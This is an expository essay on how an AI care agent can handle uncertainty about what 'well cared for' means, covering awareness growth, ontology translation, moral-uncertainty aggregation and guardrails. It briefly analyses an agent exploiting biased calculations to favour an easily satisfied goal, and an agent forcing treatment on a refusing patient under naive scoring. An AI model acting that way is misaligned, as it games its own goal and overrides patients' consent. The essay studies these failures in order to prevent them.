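Richard Jeffrey's *radical probabilism* lets an agent update its beliefs without learning any proposition for certain. In his example, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, but cannot state exactly what they learned. Similarly, a logical inductor's prices can change when a trader gains influence, even though no single theorem explains the change.

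This freedom needs some limit. In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed when a change of probabilities can count as conditioning on something in a larger set of possibilities. For a finite list, the only requirement is that any possibility with probability zero stays at zero. An agent that moved v4 from 0.125 to 0.9 for no reason would meet this requirement.

A more useful condition concerns what the agent expects of its own future estimates. Arbital writes it as

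$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}(X)\big)$$

where *X* is a quantity that the agent has not yet worked out. An agent that expects its estimate to rise after more thought should raise it now. The search after the nurse's remark meets this condition. The agent gave a 0.46 chance to finding a gentler combination, which would put v5 at 0.69, and a 0.54 chance to finding none, which would put it at 0.2. The average is 0.43, its current probability. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics places the same condition on an agent's actions, and here it applies to calculations.

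Designers can check for violations by recording the probability of each variant before and after a hundred long calculations. The rises and falls should roughly cancel out. If v5 loses 0.1 on average, the agent's unfinished reasoning has a predictable bias. A likely cause is that a search returns "none found" when it runs out of time and the agent treats this as "none exists". An agent that chooses its own calculations could exploit such a bias to make an easily satisfied variant look more probable.

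### Whether one distribution can cover both kinds of doubt

Robert Stalnaker's account of logical ignorance would make it easy to combine doubts about logic with doubts about meaning. He suggested that ignorance of a mathematical truth is ignorance of what some sentence expresses, and that people's beliefs are divided into fragments they don't always connect. The agent's doubt about whether D1 and D2 are equivalent would then be a doubt about language, like its doubt about what "well cared for" means.

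Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this strategy fails even with both parts in place. The care agent example supports their view. The agent can know what every word in L means and how the simulator works, and the hospital can confirm all of it, but the agent still has to run the 35-year search, even if we call its ignorance linguistic.

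Another approach separates uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty due to limited computation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) analyses a predictor whose estimate *Q* approximates the exact probability *P* that unlimited computation would give. If the two differ by at most δ, an estimate between ℓ + δ and *h* − δ guarantees that *P* is between ℓ and *h*. With δ = 0.05, an estimate between 0.65 and 0.85 means that *P* is between 0.6 and 0.9. More computation reduces δ, but no amount of it ensures that the predictor interprets statements, including ambiguous ones, as people intend. The paper makes a separate assumption that it does.

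The care agent needs a joint distribution, like the table with four rows, in which each row specifies both a variant and an answer to the calculation. The variants and L were independent until the nurse's remark linked them, and separate tables would lose that link. A single error bound would also be too crude. Before the nurse spoke, the agent's estimate was 0.95 and the exact figure was either 1 or 0.8, so δ would have to be 0.15. The agent couldn't tell from that bound that finishing one particular search would remove the whole error.

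In principle, a logical inductor could provide such a distribution by assigning probabilities to both "the hospital meant v5" and "L is true". Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor on a new statement produces another logical inductor, with that statement added to its axioms, so the agent could condition on the nurse's remark. But the theorems do not settle what the hospital meant, and the criterion allows many different probabilities for such a claim. It guarantees only that the probability stays away from 0 and 1 by an amount that depends on the claim's complexity. The designers would still have to supply the evidence about meaning, such as the review of old policies, and decide how much weight it deserves.

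## Revising the variants when new concepts arrive

Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses that an agent already has, so a concept missing from the care agent's list stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a chaplain points out that some patients go for days without speaking to anyone, and the staff agree that those patients are not well cared for. An agent whose variants mention only symptoms, alertness and agreement cannot learn this, however many such remarks it hears, and will treat the staff's judgements about these patients as mistakes.

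The agent needs *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider a possibility or distinction that its hypotheses did not contain. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate its two basic forms with a cinema that shows one foreign film a night. A customer thinks the film may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If the customer realises that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, each of the four possibilities splits in two, which is a *refinement*. If the customer realises that the film may be a drama, this adds two possibilities outside the original four, which is an *expansion*.

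### Splitting a condition in two

The care agent measures alertness by how quickly a patient answers a question. Suppose the ward starts to admit patients on ventilators, some of whom have been given a muscle relaxant. These patients are conscious but can't answer. The agent classes them as not alert, then learns that "alert" covers both being responsive and being conscious.

Four of the five variants mention alertness, so each now has two readings. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule for such cases. Under this rule, noticing a finer distinction is no reason to change one's confidence in the coarser possibilities, so the agent keeps the probability of each the same and divides it among its parts. With the edit-distance prior, v0 keeps its 0.5, divided between "symptom-free and responsive" and "symptom-free and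 conscious". v1 mentions only symptoms, so its 0.125 stays undivided.

Let *q* be the share that goes to "conscious", and assume it is the same for all four variants. Take a ventilated patient who is conscious, has no symptoms and has agreed to the treatment. The probability that "well cared for" applies is

$$0.25 + 0.75\,q$$

The 0.25 comes from v1 and v3, which include the patient on either reading. Before the refinement, the agent gave this patient 0.25, and an even split raises that to 0.625. Bradley's rule doesn't determine *q*, but the hospital can say which reading it had in mind.

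If designers instead run the mutation program again with the new vocabulary, the probability of v1 can fall merely because v1 doesn't mention the condition that split. For example, if both readings of v0 get a weight of 1 and each of the other seven concepts gets 1/4, the weights add up to 3.75 and the probability of v1 drops from 0.125 to 0.067.

### Adding a variant and keeping the ratios

The agent needs an expansion to represent the chaplain's point. Let H mean that the patient has had some company that day, and let v6 be "S and A and H". The probabilities of v0 to v4 already add up to 1, so the agent has to take some probability from them for v6.

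Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that it take the same proportion from each. If *P* is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and *P*⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two old hypotheses

$$\frac{P(v_i)}{P(v_j)} = \frac{P^{+}(v_i)}{P^{+}(v_j)}$$

An agent that gives v6 a probability of 0.1 therefore multiplies the other variants' probabilities by 0.9, so v0 falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and v1 to v4 fall from 0.125 to 0.1125 each. The name comes from running the process backwards. If the agent later ruled out v6, Bayes' rule would restore their original probabilities.

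The economists Karni and Vierø derive the rule from what people choose. In their model, a state of the world specifies what would result from every available act. Two acts with two possible results make four states. Discovering a third result makes nine, while discovering a third act makes eight, because each of the original four splits in two. For a new result, the derivation depends on assuming that the discovery doesn't change preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. If two treatment plans would do equally well if v6 were correct, the agent's preference between them should be the same as it was before anybody thought of v6. This can hold in every such case only if the ratios between the old variants' probabilities stay the same.

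The theory also covers states that people could describe but believed to be impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Anyone who had given a link between the water and the fever a probability of zero could never have accepted it by Bayes' rule. The care agent would be in the same position if its designers had removed a variant from the list as absurd and later changed their minds.

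The theory doesn't determine how probable v6 should be. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply a prior either. The comparison is fair, but a hospital can debate a prior for weeks before it switches the agent on, whereas it may have to choose a probability for v6 while patients are waiting. Only v6 excludes a patient who is symptom-free, alert and willing but has had no company, so the agent's doubt about that patient's care depends entirely on this probability.

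The figure must also account for evidence that the agent received before it thought of v6. An agent that has kept its evidence can return to its original prior, assign v6 some probability there, and repeat every update. The ratios among the old variants will stay the same if their relative priors and the likelihoods have not changed, but sometimes one or the other should change.

### When the ratios ought to change

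The likelihoods change if the new possibility concerns the evidence. When a carer said that a sedated, symptom-free patient was not well cared for, the odds of v0 against v1 rose from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1. Suppose the agent now becomes aware that carers sometimes say this about any patient, as a protest about staff shortages. It thinks there is an even chance that this remark was a protest. If it was, the remark had a probability of 0.9 under either variant. The likelihood under v0 is therefore still 0.9, but under v1 it rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The odds should fall to 7.2 to 1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 36 to 1.

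Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is compelling only under the special assumptions its advocates introduce, and is not a general requirement of rationality. They argue that growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities and can change how any two propositions bear on each other, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

Mahtani reports that they keep a restricted version, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions if both are incompatible with everything new, or if supposing that one of the new propositions is true would not change the ratio. The nurse's protest meets neither condition. Supposing that the remark was a protest would return the odds to 4 to 1.

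Mahtani's own counterexamples are harder to avoid. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The restricted version allows a sensible answer, such as 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

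The second case has the same structure. You are sure that a coin is fair and that its tails side shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each get 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The restricted rule keeps heads and "lion" equal, because neither is compatible with Stonehenge. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads must fall to 0.4, although you still know that the coin is fair. Heads should instead stay at 0.5, and "lion" should fall to 0.3. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will save the principle, and that an account of awareness growth has to consider how people were already disposed to treat possibilities they hadn't thought of.

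The care agent can face exactly the same problem as in the coin case. The review of the hospital's old policies found that 40 out of 100 definitions lacked a condition their authors had forgotten. The whole 0.4 probability of a forgotten condition went to v4, because agreement was the only condition anyone could think of. Now that v6 is a second candidate, the agent could give it a probability of 0.2 either by splitting the 0.4 equally between v4 and v6 or by scaling down the probabilities of all the old variants.

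| Variant | Before | Ratios kept | Rate of forgotten conditions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0: S and A | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| v1: S | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| v2: A | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| v3: S or A | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| v4: S and A and C | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.20 |
| v6: S and A and H | none | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The last column is correct if the review is the only evidence. Scaling implies that the authors forgot a condition 52 per cent of the time, which contradicts the review. For a symptom-free, alert patient who has company but hasn't agreed to treatment, the probability that "well cared for" applies is 0.68 if the agent keeps the ratios and 0.80 if it keeps the rate. To choose correctly between the two, the agent needs a record of each probability and what it was based on.

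Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the new possibility should enter at probability zero and be raised in a later step. Mahtani answers that the later step can't be Bayesian updating, which never raises a probability of zero. Defenders can also reply that "the singer is a tenant" was a different proposition before the discovery, so the rule doesn't apply to it. But if every discovery changed every proposition, the rule would never apply. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes the difficulty as a reason to separate two stages. The agent first works out how its old propositions fit into the new space, and only then assigns probabilities. For the care agent, the first stage would include deciding whether "the authors forgot a condition" still means the same as "v4 is correct".

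Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the original theorem so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states. Pettigrew examined whether the arguments for Bayesian updating extend to growing awareness, and writes that there is still no satisfactory account of when and how growing awareness should change a person's probabilities.

### Whether a longer list is a better one

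Standard measures of accuracy can count adding v6 as a loss, even though it seems like an improvement. In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr asks how to compare two sets of beliefs when one covers propositions that the other doesn't. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth. Carr imagines someone who gives 0.8 to a truth and 0.2 to its negation, for a penalty of 0.04 each. The person then considers a second question and gives 0.6 to the true answer and 0.4 to the false one, for a penalty of 0.16 each.

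The total penalty rises from 0.08 to 0.40, and the average from 0.04 to 0.10, although the person now leans the right way on two questions instead of one. By either measure, a person gets a perfect score by having opinions only about tautologies and contradictions. If we add up rewards for accuracy instead of penalties, almost any new belief improves the score, even a foolish one.

Carr's most promising alternative treats having no opinion as the same as being as undecided as possible, so new beliefs are an improvement if they do better than chance. But what counts as undecided depends on how the possibilities are divided up, and Carr accepts that there may be no objective way to divide them. An agent undecided between "company" and "no company" gives the patient having company a probability of one half, while an agent undecided between "family", "friends" and "nobody" gives it two thirds.

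A hospital that compares versions of its agent by the average accuracy of their beliefs about variants could therefore end up choosing the version with the fewest variants. It can avoid this by scoring every version on the same questions about the same patients, because adding v6 then affects the score only by changing the agent's predictions.

Carr also defends keeping the concepts one has. On the strongest version of this view, evidence could justify never applying a distinction, but not losing the ability to draw it. Someone who discards a misguided concept can no longer tell exactly what the people who use it believe. The care agent may be sure that the hospital did not mean v1 and still need v1 to understand a nurse who did. Carr is writing about ideal reasoners with unlimited storage. A real agent will have to drop some variants, but it can keep a record of them.

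### Reserving probability for what is missing

Designers can prepare for new variants by including a *catch-all* hypothesis, "the hospital meant something not on this list". If the catch-all has probability 0.1 and someone proposes v6, the agent can take v6's probability from the catch-all and leave the probabilities of v0 to v4 unchanged. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism along these lines, against the widespread belief that catch-all propositions are defective. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, meaning that people who think of a new possibility have learned to tell apart cases they previously lumped together.

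The practical difficulty is deciding how probable a carer's remark would be if the hospital meant something that nobody has thought of. Suppose carers judge ten patients who are symptom-free, alert and willing, and call all of them well cared for. All five variants include these patients, so each gives the ten judgements a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the catch-all gives each judgement a probability of 0.5, its likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Its probability then falls from 0.1 to 0.0003, and the agent becomes nearly certain that its list is complete. Yet if all ten patients had company, v6 would have predicted the judgements just as well as v0, so the evidence has no bearing on whether the list is complete.

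A more flexible catch-all assumes that carers judge each kind of patient to be well cared for at some unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. The table compares the two catch-alls, with a prior of 0.1 in each case. In the second row, carers say that six of twenty patients of the same kind are not well cared for. The listed variants, with an error rate of one in ten, predict about two.

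| Carers' judgements | Coin-toss catch-all | Flexible catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 approve, none disapprove | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 14 approve, 6 disapprove | 0.32 | 0.37 |

In both versions, the catch-all's probability rises when every listed variant predicts badly, but only in the flexible version does it stay substantial while predictions are good. Neither version identifies what is missing. A rise in the catch-all is a signal for someone to look at the six patients and notice that nobody had visited them. A catch-all for what the hospital means also doesn't cover unforeseen explanations of the evidence, such as nurses protesting about staffing. Those need a separate allowance in the likelihoods.

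An agent with a catch-all also has to value outcomes under it. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine, and the extended theory assigns a utility to consequences that may not exist. The care agent would have to judge whether a sedated patient would be well cared for if the hospital meant "something else". If the agent gives every option the same value under the catch-all, the catch-all will never change which option the agent prefers.

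In a talk on joint work with Steele, Stefansson argued that there are hardly any general constraints on how people respond to growing awareness, but surprisingly strict ones on how they can expect themselves to respond. For example, if the care agent were sure that next month's new variant, whatever it was, would lead it to halve its confidence in v1, it would be odd for it to keep acting on its current confidence until then.

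### Translating a goal into a new ontology

All these methods assume that the agent can still recognise its old hypotheses. If it replaces its whole model of the world, the new model may not include "symptom-free" or "alert" among its states. De Blanc described this problem, called an *ontological crisis*, in 2011 and proposed a method for resolving it.

De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, for much the same reason that Dewey objected to reward signals, although this would avoid the crisis because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc's method instead translates a utility function from the old model into the new one. It applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action *x*, a matrix *Tˣ*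 contains the probabilities of moving between states, and another matrix, *A*, contains the probability of each reading in each state.

Call the old model 0 and the new one 1. The translation is a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, and to match them perfectly if they have the same structure. To find it, the method also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, and chooses the pair that minimises

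$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)\Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

Here *D* is the sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. This divergence measures how badly an approximate distribution predicts what the true one produces, and it is zero when the two are the same. (The paper prints an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but its prose describes the terms shown here.)

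The first term compares two predictions of what action *x* does to a state of the new model. The new model makes one directly. For the other, φ translates the state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of *x*, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back. The term is small if the two predictions are nearly the same. The second term makes the same comparison starting from a state of the old model, and the last two terms compare the sensor readings.

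De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. The search started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and it got stuck in several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

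| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, which agrees with intuition. Translating from the old corridor to the new one and back loses little information. Each end returns to itself with near certainty, and each of the two inner places does so with a probability of about 0.85.

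Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four places. The same map would give the five places in the new corridor utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The 0.496 for the middle place is a fixed part of the goal. It doesn't measure uncertainty about whether that place is "really" the old third place, because the agent already knows everything about the corridor.

The map also preserves only what matters for prediction. Suppose the old model of the ward distinguished patients who had agreed to treatment from those who hadn't, but nothing the agent could later observe depended on the difference. The sum of divergences would then be the same however φ distributed new states between the two kinds. Under v4, one kind has utility 1 and the other 0, so the search's arbitrary choice between equally good maps could determine the utility of the new states.

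De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it does not handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. In practice, de Blanc expects that a programmer might give the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies and have the goal translated into all of them before switching the agent on. That would protect the agent only against ontology changes that somebody had foreseen.

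### Several candidates instead of one translation

De Blanc admits that, at a stretch, the corridor agent might also have been right to stop one place short of the end, since the corridor turned out to be longer than expected. A method that returns a single map omits that alternative. Armstrong's concept extrapolation requires several candidate extensions when a concept breaks down. In his interview with AXRP, he says that choosing among the candidates is often the easier part, and that the larger problem is making sure they include the right one.

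Armstrong's toy formalism resembles de Blanc's method. A world model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, temperature and volume, related by the ideal gas law. A more detailed model describes the gas's atoms. Translating between the two sets of features makes it possible to compare the models' predictions. The change is a pure refinement if the old predictions are exact statistical summaries of the new model. But if the gas contains several kinds of atom, the predictions may differ slightly, in which case the new model also reveals errors in the old one. Armstrong worked this out in category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with structures and the maps between them. He isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking, because it is general enough to produce both examples where extrapolation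 succeeds and examples where it is hopeless.

Armstrong suggests that a concept has a single natural extension when the old version approximated something simple that was there all along. Mass is one of many examples from physics. "Temperature" has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold, while the ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is mostly clear. Armstrong thinks they would be much harder to extend if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. "Well cared for" has probably been more like "temperature", with more than one natural extension, since the ward began to admit conscious patients who can't respond.

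The tests Armstrong described in 2022 used images. In one, every smiling face in the training set had the word "happy" written on it, and every other face had "sad". When later shown a smiling face marked "sad", the system should produce two candidates for what its labels meant, the expression and the text. Armstrong's company published this test as a benchmark. In another test, a picture of two zeros, one above the other, was labelled "zero", and a picture of two ones was labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also separate the two classes. Unlabelled pictures help narrow the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top" and "bottom", but if they show digits made of mismatched halves, other candidates are useful. Armstrong reports that his team could do this with relatively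 standard training methods, though it had not yet published how at the time.

The same idea could tell the care agent when to split a condition. The distinction between responsive and conscious made no difference while every patient was either both or neither. With the first ventilated patients, the two no longer coincide, and the agent can detect this from monitoring data before anyone labels a case. It could then add both readings of "alert" and ask which one the hospital meant. Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for present systems, but on a hospital ward there are people the agent can ask.

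He also criticises Bayesian methods, saying that they produce a huge number of candidates but already have a prior, "which is a bit of a cheat". He still wants an agent's changes of value to look Bayesian in retrospect, as if the agent had been gathering information about a fixed goal from the start, because agents that depart from that pattern tend to be exploitable or unstable.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, doubted that the approach can do without a prior. His objection resembles the "grue" puzzle. The record of Bitcoin transactions grows nearly every day, and any value can be extended so that it reverses once the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong answered that such oddities mostly cancel out when the agent averages over them. For example, an extension in which a value disappears tomorrow balances one in which it doubles. But Filan pointed out that averaging a value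 with its reversal gives zero. Balancing a reversal would take an extension that triples the value, and someone has to decide that the two are equally plausible.

When Filan pressed him, Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the fact that human values in general don't reverse without a reason, and to people's preferences about how their values should change. Together these amount to a prior over extensions, though nobody has written it down. The care agent's designers have a partial substitute in the vocabulary of conditions used to build variants. If no condition mentions the date or the number of patients treated so far, no mutation can produce a concept of good care that reverses on the thousandth patient.

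## Acting while the variants disagree

The care agent has to treat patients before it knows which variant is correct. The simplest rule gives an option a score of 1 under each variant by which the patient would be well cared for and 0 under the others, then averages the scores, weighted by the variants' probabilities, as in Bostrom's formula. After the carer's remark about a sedated patient, v0 has a probability of 0.643, v2 and v4 have 0.161 each, and v1 and v3 have 0.018 each. The agent might then have a patient who is awake and in pain and has not agreed to any treatment.

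| Option | Variants that count the patient as well cared for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | v2, v3 | 0.179 |
| Sedate | v1, v3 | 0.036 |
| Give an ordinary painkiller without agreement | v0 to v3 | 0.839 |
| Seek agreement, then give the painkiller | all five | 1 minus the cost of seeking it |

The agent seeks agreement if the loss from doing so is less than 0.161, where a loss of 1 is as bad as one patient losing good care. The threshold was 0.125 before the remark, so evidence that made v4 more probable also made the agent more willing to ask. Both thresholds apply only if the patient is certain to say yes. If one patient in five refuses, the threshold after the remark falls to 0.129.

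Less reassuringly, if the patient refuses the painkiller, the agent gives it anyway, because that scores 0.839 and leaving the patient in pain scores 0.179. Making v4 more important doesn't help, because v4 is a yes-or-no concept, and a patient in pain and a patient treated by force both fail it and score 0. For the agent to respect the refusal, designers would have to give forced treatment a score below about −4.1 under v4.

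### What an answer is worth

The agent can also ask the hospital whether good care requires the patient's agreement. The *value of information* is the score the agent expects if it chooses after hearing the answer, minus the score it expects if it chooses now. Suppose seeking agreement lowers the score by 0.1. Without the hospital's answer, the agent seeks agreement and scores 0.9. With a reliable answer, it has a probability of 0.839 of learning that it can skip seeking agreement and score 1. Otherwise it still scores 0.9. Its expected score with the answer is therefore 0.984, so the answer is worth 0.084 for one patient and 8.4 for a hundred such patients.

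More generally, let *p* be the probability of v4 and *c* the loss from seeking agreement. The answer is worth (1 − *p*)*c* if *c* is below *p*, and *p*(1 − *c*) if *c* is above *p*. Its value is highest when *c* equals *p*, where it is 0.135 here.

The agent gains nothing from an answer that cannot change its choice. If the hospital says that good care does not require agreement, v0 to v3 remain, and all four count this patient as well cared for after the painkiller. The agent then has no reason to ask which of the four the hospital meant, and designers should not assume that it is sure of the meaning because it doesn't ask.

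### Putting the variants on one scale

If a programmer multiplies v4's scores by ten, the agent's beliefs about what the hospital meant stay the same, but the threshold for seeking agreement rises from 0.161 to 1.61. If seeking agreement takes staff time, the agent would now let one other patient go without good care to obtain a single agreement.

Philosophers know this difficulty from moral uncertainty, in which a person divides their confidence among whole moral theories. The most popular rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the option with the strongest reasons on average across the theories, weighted by confidence in each. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a theory measured in "micro-utils" will get undue weight against one measured in "utils", because the smaller unit gives larger numbers. *Moral Uncertainty and the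 Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls the rule arguably unsuitable for artificial agents, because theories that attach very high stakes to most situations can dominate every decision.

The variants' scores may have no obvious common unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. This is wrong under average utilitarianism and required under total utilitarianism, but nothing in either theory determines which one makes the wrong choice a greater wrong. The article examines methods that rescale each theory's scores so that some statistic of them is equal across theories. These methods give the care agent different thresholds when applied to the four options above, with the cost in v0's units.

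| Statistic that the method equalises | Weight of v4 relative to v0 | Threshold for seeking agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst | 1 | 0.16 |
| Best minus average | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Average minus worst | 2 | 0.32 |
| Variance | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| Average distance from the median | 2 | 0.32 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.33 | 0.21 |

Ted Lockhart proposed the first method, which equalises the gap between the best and worst scores. Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could just as well use the gap between the best and the average. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* defends best minus average on the ground that an agent's job is to improve on what a random policy would achieve. The normalisation article tentatively prefers variance, the only method it could derive from reasonable axioms under both of its ways of giving every theory an "equal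 say". But variance depends on the list of options, so adding a placebo, which would leave the patient awake and in pain, raises that threshold from 0.19 to 0.20.

Rescaling separately for each decision can also give an agent cyclic preferences. With only two options, all these methods scale every theory's preference to the same size, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by probability. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three treatments as ABC, BCA and CAB. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. Such cycles can arise only when the variants are graded rather than yes-or-no. The article therefore favours fixing the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face.

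When every variant is a guess about what the same hospital meant, designers can ask the hospital how bad it thinks forced treatment is and use its answer to set the scale of the utilities. They can't do this for two moral theories, which have no common author. The hospital's answer is a better source for the scale than any of these statistics, because a statistical method would give v4 as much influence as the other variants even if the hospital thought that lack of agreement was a minor fault.

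Designers could also vary the weights by situation, for example by making v4 count for more in surgery. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of such schemes can lead an agent to choose one option over another that every variant scores higher. Suppose one variant scores two treatments at 0.6 and 0.7, and another scores them at 0.2 and 0.3. Both score the second treatment higher. If the agent uses the first variant to judge the first treatment and the second variant to judge the second, it compares 0.6 with 0.3 and picks the first treatment. Using one set of probabilities for all the options in a decision prevents this.

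### Staking everything on the likelier goal

An agent that maximises expected utility may act entirely on the more probable of two goals, even when it seems reasonable to demand that it save something for the other. Suppose a ward has 100 patients who are awake and in pain, and the only drug that relieves pain also sedates. The agent gives probability 0.6 to variant v1, which counts each sedated patient as a success, and 0.4 to v2, which counts each patient left awake, and it expects no further evidence. Sedating a patient adds 0.6 to the expected number of successes and leaving one awake adds 0.4, so the agent sedates all 100 and expects 60 successes. If it sedated 60 and left 40 awake, it would expect only 52 successes, but it would be certain of at least 40.

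The agent acts on v1 for every patient because each success adds the same utility. If the hospital thinks that failing the whole ward is more than twice as bad as failing half of it, each further success should add less utility than the one before. With a utility equal to the square root of the number of successes, the agent would sedate 69 patients and leave 31 awake. The demand is then a claim about how the hospital values different totals, and maximising expected utility can satisfy it without a special rule.

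Some philosophers would divide resources even without diminishing returns. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split their money in proportion to their confidence in the theory behind each. They accept that this cannot be a general rule, because it gives no guidance when the options are indivisible and can be disastrous when half-measures interact. In one of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills them all. Similarly, an agent that gave every patient 60 per cent of a dose might leave them all both drowsy and in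 pain.

They propose that the decision-maker imagine a representative for each theory and work out what bargain they would strike. In their view, this avoids comparisons between theories and removes the problem of fanaticism. A standard method, due to John Nash, is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. Raising each gain to the power of the theory's probability gives more weight to more probable theories. If both variants would have no successes without a deal, the result is 60 sedated patients and 40 awake.

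The result depends heavily on what "without a deal" means. If it means leaving the ward as it is, with the patients awake, v2 already has 100 successes and its representative would veto all sedation. *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* finds bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively concludes that expected choiceworthiness is the better approach.

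### Cautious rules

An agent could instead judge each option by the variant under which it does worst. This rule protects patients against every mistake on the list, but it ignores how probable the mistakes are. The agent would accept any loss below 1 to obtain agreement, even if v4 had a probability of one in a million.

Using a *conservative concept*, which applies only to cases that every variant includes, has a similar effect. The only patients included under all of v0 to v4 are those who are symptom-free, alert and willing, so the conservative concept is v4 itself. Adding v6 would narrow it to patients who had also had company. Adding an absurd variant such as "symptom-free and not alert" would leave no patients. The agent also cannot treat doing nothing as a safe fallback, because a patient left in pain is not well cared for under v0, v1 or v4.

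Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, limit the worst case to theories that are still plausible. They assume that the theories cover different interpretations of "harm" as well as different accounts of the world, so variants can be among them. Put the variants in order of decreasing probability. The *n*th variant is plausible if

$$P(v_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(v_m)$$

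where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A guardrail then blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a limit under some plausible theory. With α = 0.1, the plausible variants are v0, v2 and v4.

The method guarantees that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the plausible set. While it stays there, the highest estimate of harm in the set is never below the true figure. Suppose v4 is correct and had a prior of 0.125. To be 95 per cent sure of keeping it, designers need an α below 0.00625. An α that low also keeps v1 and v3, so the method again uses the worst case over the whole list. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of keeping v4 is less than 20 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the true theory being on the list and the likelihoods being right.

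Bengio and his co-authors tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever gave a random reward whose average depended on the lever's known features and on hidden weights that the agent had to learn. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, and an episode lasted at most 25 turns. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a small α blocked almost everything, so the machine rarely exploded and the agent collected little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked little and the machine exploded often. With middling values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The experiment is clearer evidence of a trade-off between safety and usefulness than of an advantage over averaging.

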